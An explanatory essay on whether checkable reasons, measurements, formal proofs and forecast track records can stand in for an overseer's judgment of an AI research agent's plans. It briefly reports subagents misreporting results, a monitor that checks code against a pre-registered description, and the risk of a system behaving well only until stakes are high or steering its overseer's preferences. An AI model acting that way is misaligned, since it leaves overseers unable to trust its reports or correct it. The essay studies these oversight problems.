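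## How much of research judgment checkable reasons can replace

An overseer can check some of the reasons for a research plan on the day he receives them, some only after the project ends, and some not at all. Whether reasons can replace his judgment depends on which kind determines the decision about the plan.

### A budget request and its reasons

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 GPU-days of computing for the next three months (a GPU-day is one AI chip running for a day). Experiment A would filter the training text more strictly, which should reduce the computing needed for training by about 10%. Experiment B would train a large model on practice problems written by another model. An AI system working as a researcher asks for 7,000 GPU-days for B, which leaves too little for A. The overseer who has to approve the request is a worse researcher than the system.

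| Reason for choosing B | Kind of reason | How the overseer can check it | What he still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| B beat the current method by 2, 4 and 6 points on three successively larger models | Reported fact | Read the logs and rerun the smallest comparison | Whether the test measures the right thing, and what the system left out |
| The gain will therefore last in much larger models | Inference | Verify the steps and try a fourth size | Whether the trend continues beyond the sizes tested |
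| B has an 80% chance of gaining at least 5 points at full scale | Forecast | Write it down, wait and score it | How far to believe it today |
| Better reasoning matters more than cheaper training | Priority | No check exists | All of it |

Reported facts are the easiest to check. If each run on the smallest model takes 5 GPU-days, the overseer can repeat five runs with B and five without using 50 GPU-days, less than 1% of the request. He needs no research judgment to compare the new scores with the reported ones, but he does need it to notice that the test problems closely resemble the ones B trains on, which would make the gain look larger than it is.

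The inference is harder to check. Three unrelated numbers would come out in rising order one time in six, so the overseer might pay for a run at another size. He could also ask a second AI system to look for flaws in the argument, though a long argument may contain a flaw that no critic can find. If the full-size model is 100 times larger than the largest one in the pilot, checking the steps won't tell him whether the trend lasts that far. That step is a guess about how neural networks behave, and he can only test it by paying for the full-size run.

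The laboratory's leaders can set part of the priority themselves. They do not need to be better researchers than the system to decide whether they prefer better reasoning or cheaper training. But the system may also favour B because B's result would open up more new research than A's, and it takes a good researcher to assess that.

Much depends on the parts he can't check. Suppose the leaders value a five-point gain as highly as a 25% saving on training, and place no value on a smaller gain. If B has an 80% chance of success, it is worth 0.8 × 25 = 20, twice A's 10. If the chance is 30%, B is worth 7.5 and A is the better choice. B is better whenever its chance is above 40%. The overseer can confirm every score in the logs and still not know whether the true chance is above 40%.

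The request also doesn't cover experiments that nobody proposed. A third experiment might answer the same question as B using 500 GPU-days, but an overseer who reads only the case for B over A would not learn of it. Thinking of such experiments is a large part of what an experienced researcher contributes.

### What experts could tell from reading a proposal

Even experts may learn little about an idea's worth by reading it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, which other experts had already rated on paper. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of them, and human experts the other 19. The researchers received ideas at random within topics they had chosen and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change the details of the experiments but not the core method. Then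 58 reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before researchers carried out the ideas, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure. Afterward, the human ideas had higher averages, but there were so few ideas that this difference could be chance. There is better evidence that scores fell more for the AI ideas, as they did on all four measures.

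For an overseer, it matters more whether the ideas that scored best before being carried out also scored best afterward, and they mostly didn't. The correlation between the overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The AI ideas that had looked most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the rest (a correlation of −0.32). These figures are rough, and a study of 19 human ideas could easily miss a moderate relation.

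Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work and rated the paper that would result. Once they saw results, they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned before. An overseer could have asked about some of this in advance. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that, according to the researcher who had to use it, doesn't exist. Six others called for studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the main result. Requiring every proposal to list its data, costs and competing methods would catch such faults, but it wouldn't show whether the idea works.

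### Good engineering on a badly judged project

AI agents can now carry out a whole research project, which gives an overseer much more to inspect than a proposal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. For each project, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

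The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. Five times, an agent working on a subtask misreported a result, and the coordinating agent, which had been told to double-check, caught the error each time. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable.

The agents' judgment failed later, when early tests went badly. They gave up their most ambitious ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the other project, the agent tried several signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal exists. One of the paper's authors called that conclusion "a huge leap".

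A reader who can follow the argument can spot that leap, and the agent's AI reviewer did spot it. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts did. But they listed the fatal faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, mostly responding by adding caveats. In the budget request, a second AI system might likewise give the overseer twenty true objections to experiment B. He could confirm each of them and still not realise that the ninth is a reason to cancel the project.

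The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft over fifteen rounds, but this does not show that AI systems can already judge research better than they can do it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than experts do.

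Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had done the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but companies have released stronger models since.

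### When a measurement decides

The same model did far better when its work could be tested objectively. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten common faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent proposes a training method, applies it to a small model for about half an hour and receives a score based on three to five public tests.

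The score is the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes on each test. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, so an agent can't do well by fixing only part of the problem. Methods that damage the model's general abilities don't count.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for all ten faults, the agents found methods that also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

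Their experiment includes a legible reasoning requirement. Before training, each agent has to write a short paper that explains its method and the motivation for it. A monitor rejects the method if the code differs materially from the paper's description. The system freezes the paper before any results come in, so the agent can't revise it to rationalize the outcome. The paper lets people understand and reuse the method, but it doesn't have to convince anyone that the method will work, because tests measure whether it does.

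People still had to choose the faults and the tests, and the choice mattered. When agents optimized for a single test, their methods didn't generalize.

An overseer could treat part of the budget request the same way. He could give A and B 100 GPU-days each and compare the results without needing a persuasive memo for either. But the system requested 7,000 GPU-days for B based on a prediction about a size nobody has tried, and a small trial can't test that prediction.

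### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Mathematics is the most favourable case for checkable reasons, because a computer can verify every step of a proof once mathematicians have translated it into a language such as Lean. If Lean accepts the translation, the conclusion almost certainly follows from the assumptions.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), whereas every result in OpenAI's earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer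 science*, had one. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the statement that someone typed in. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version mistakenly also requires the number to be odd, no number meets the conditions, so the statement has no exceptions and Lean will accept a trivial proof of it. Only a person who reads the statement and knows what it should mean will notice the mistake.

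OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, seems to be a less serious case. OpenAI published it in September with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who worked through the paper to understand the verified proof were studying a different argument.

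A correct result may also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant and found only one with a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Other experts couldn't follow the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

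Lean could verify very little of the case for experiment B, perhaps a derivation behind the method or a proof that some code is correct. The chance of success would still depend on how a large neural network responds to the new training problems, which Lean can't check because no formal statement of it exists.

### Trusting a record instead of reasons

The overseer could also ignore the system's reasons and check how often it has been right before. Most people trust weather forecasts on this basis, without understanding the physics.

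Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can be trusted in this way in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and had models predict which idea had done better on the same tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known outcomes and gave it a tool for searching older papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The system picked the winner 77% of the time, while leading models without this training did no better than guessing.

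Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts, five for each topic, to judge 45 of the pairs. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the system's lead is uncertain, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. On unpublished projects, which included ideas from an AI system, the trained model was right 63.6% of the time.

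GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy when Wen and colleagues trained it only on which idea had won, but 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. The model had written the reasoning examples itself before this training, when it was near chance at the task and probably reasoned badly, so better explanations might have helped. Still, the most accurate version gives an overseer a verdict with no argument to check. Similar training also worked in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), though the researchers haven't yet shown how much such forecasts help people choose projects.

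An overseer who relies on a record needs a way to score forecasts that come as probabilities. A common one is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the system gave ten earlier experiments an 80% chance of success, and five of them succeeded. Its score is

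(5 × (0.8 − 1)² + 5 × (0.8 − 0)²) ÷ 10 = (0.2 + 3.2) ÷ 10 = 0.34.

Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The overseer now has grounds to doubt the 80% for experiment B, even if he can't follow any of the reasons for it.

If eight of the ten had succeeded, the score would have been a respectable 0.16. But if eight in ten experiments at this laboratory usually succeed, a system could get that score by always predicting 80%, even if it couldn't tell a good experiment from a bad one. The overseer should therefore compare the system's score with that of a forecaster who knows only the usual success rate.

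A system builds a track record on large experiments slowly. If each experiment takes three months and the laboratory runs one at a time, ten take two and a half years. Even then, a system whose experiments succeed only half the time has about a one in eighteen chance of eight or more successes. By then the laboratory will probably have replaced the system several times, and a new model may not judge research the way its predecessor did. Forecasts about small experiments can be checked much sooner, but a system could be good at those and poor at predicting what happens at full scale.

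A laboratory sees results only from the projects it runs. If it funds B, it will learn whether B gained five points but not how much A would have saved. A system that always argued for projects like B could build up a good record while the laboratory kept passing over better ones. To detect this, the laboratory would have to fund some rejected proposals at random. Five percent of the budget, or 500 GPU-days, would cover some small experiments but nothing the size of B. A good record is also weak evidence of how a system will act when the stakes are high, since it may behave well only until then.

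Reasons can make the record grow faster. Say the system explains that B works because its practice problems are harder than the existing ones. B should then lose most of its gain if easy problems are used instead, and the laboratory can test that on the smallest model within days. If several such predictions fail, the overseer can stop trusting the system's explanations long before the large experiment would have ended. If they succeed, he has learned something about B, though he still can't be sure that the explanation was the system's real reason for proposing it.

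### Teaching the overseer

Explanations might also make the overseer a better judge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They extracted chess concepts from the program, including some that may go beyond what people know, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrate them. All four got better at solving such positions.

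People can therefore learn at least some of a superhuman system's knowledge. But these four were already among the best players in the world, and getting better at selected positions is far from playing like AlphaZero. The overseer in the budget example starts much further behind. Chess is also easier to practise, because a student can try a hundred positions in an afternoon and see at once which he got wrong.

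The overseer could get similar practice in research from old experiments. He could study hundreds of past choices like the one between A and B, commit to an answer each time, then read the system's explanation and see what happened. The 6,000 pairs that Wen and colleagues collected would be a good start, and their experts' results leave plenty of room for improvement. This would take time, though, and would mostly teach him what worked on older models. If the system also picked the examples, it could train him to share its preferences.

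### Which alignment research people can evaluate

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others. He is especially optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both. If that succeeds, he thinks, laboratories could do a huge amount of this research and use the results to help automate the rest safely. The rest includes conceptual work, where people have to judge arguments that no experiment or proof can settle.

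AI agents might first develop better lie detectors, which researchers can test on models they have deliberately trained to lie. People could then use the detectors when they ask an AI system for its honest opinion of a conceptual argument. The detectors would remove one reason to distrust the opinion, though they wouldn't show that it was right.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the first half of this plan, since agents reduced all ten of the faults they worked on. But the researchers picked those faults partly because public tests for them exist. They contrast these faults with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Whether success on measurable faults carries over to those tasks remains untested.

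Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the most serious reason to doubt that step. They argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if the agents have no hidden goals and aren't trying to sabotage the work. Alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise, and flawed human judgment on these tasks can let an agent's errors pass unnoticed. This could produce a compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessment, and a laboratory that relies on it could unintentionally deploy a misaligned superintelligence.

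This also affects the empirical half of Carlsmith's plan. Suppose agents run 200 experiments on a new model, all fair and easy to reproduce. Someone still has to decide whether the experiments cover the ways the model could fail, and whether its behaviour in tests will carry over to real use. Rerunning the experiments can't settle this, and the missing experiment may be one that neither the agents nor the overseers thought of. OpenBrain's staff face this kind of decision in *AI 2027* when they read safety cases that AIs wrote.

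A defender of the plan could answer that human researchers working alone would face the same decision with fewer results and worse tools. That is a good reason to automate the checkable work, but it doesn't show that the tools will improve people's judgment enough for them to make the decision safely.

A LessWrong comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that developers can ultimately judge progress in capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from failures. For alignment, they depend on human judgment that may be wrong, and they may not get a second attempt. If the commenter is right, a laboratory that automates whatever it can check will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, leaving people less time to learn how to judge the work that can't be checked.
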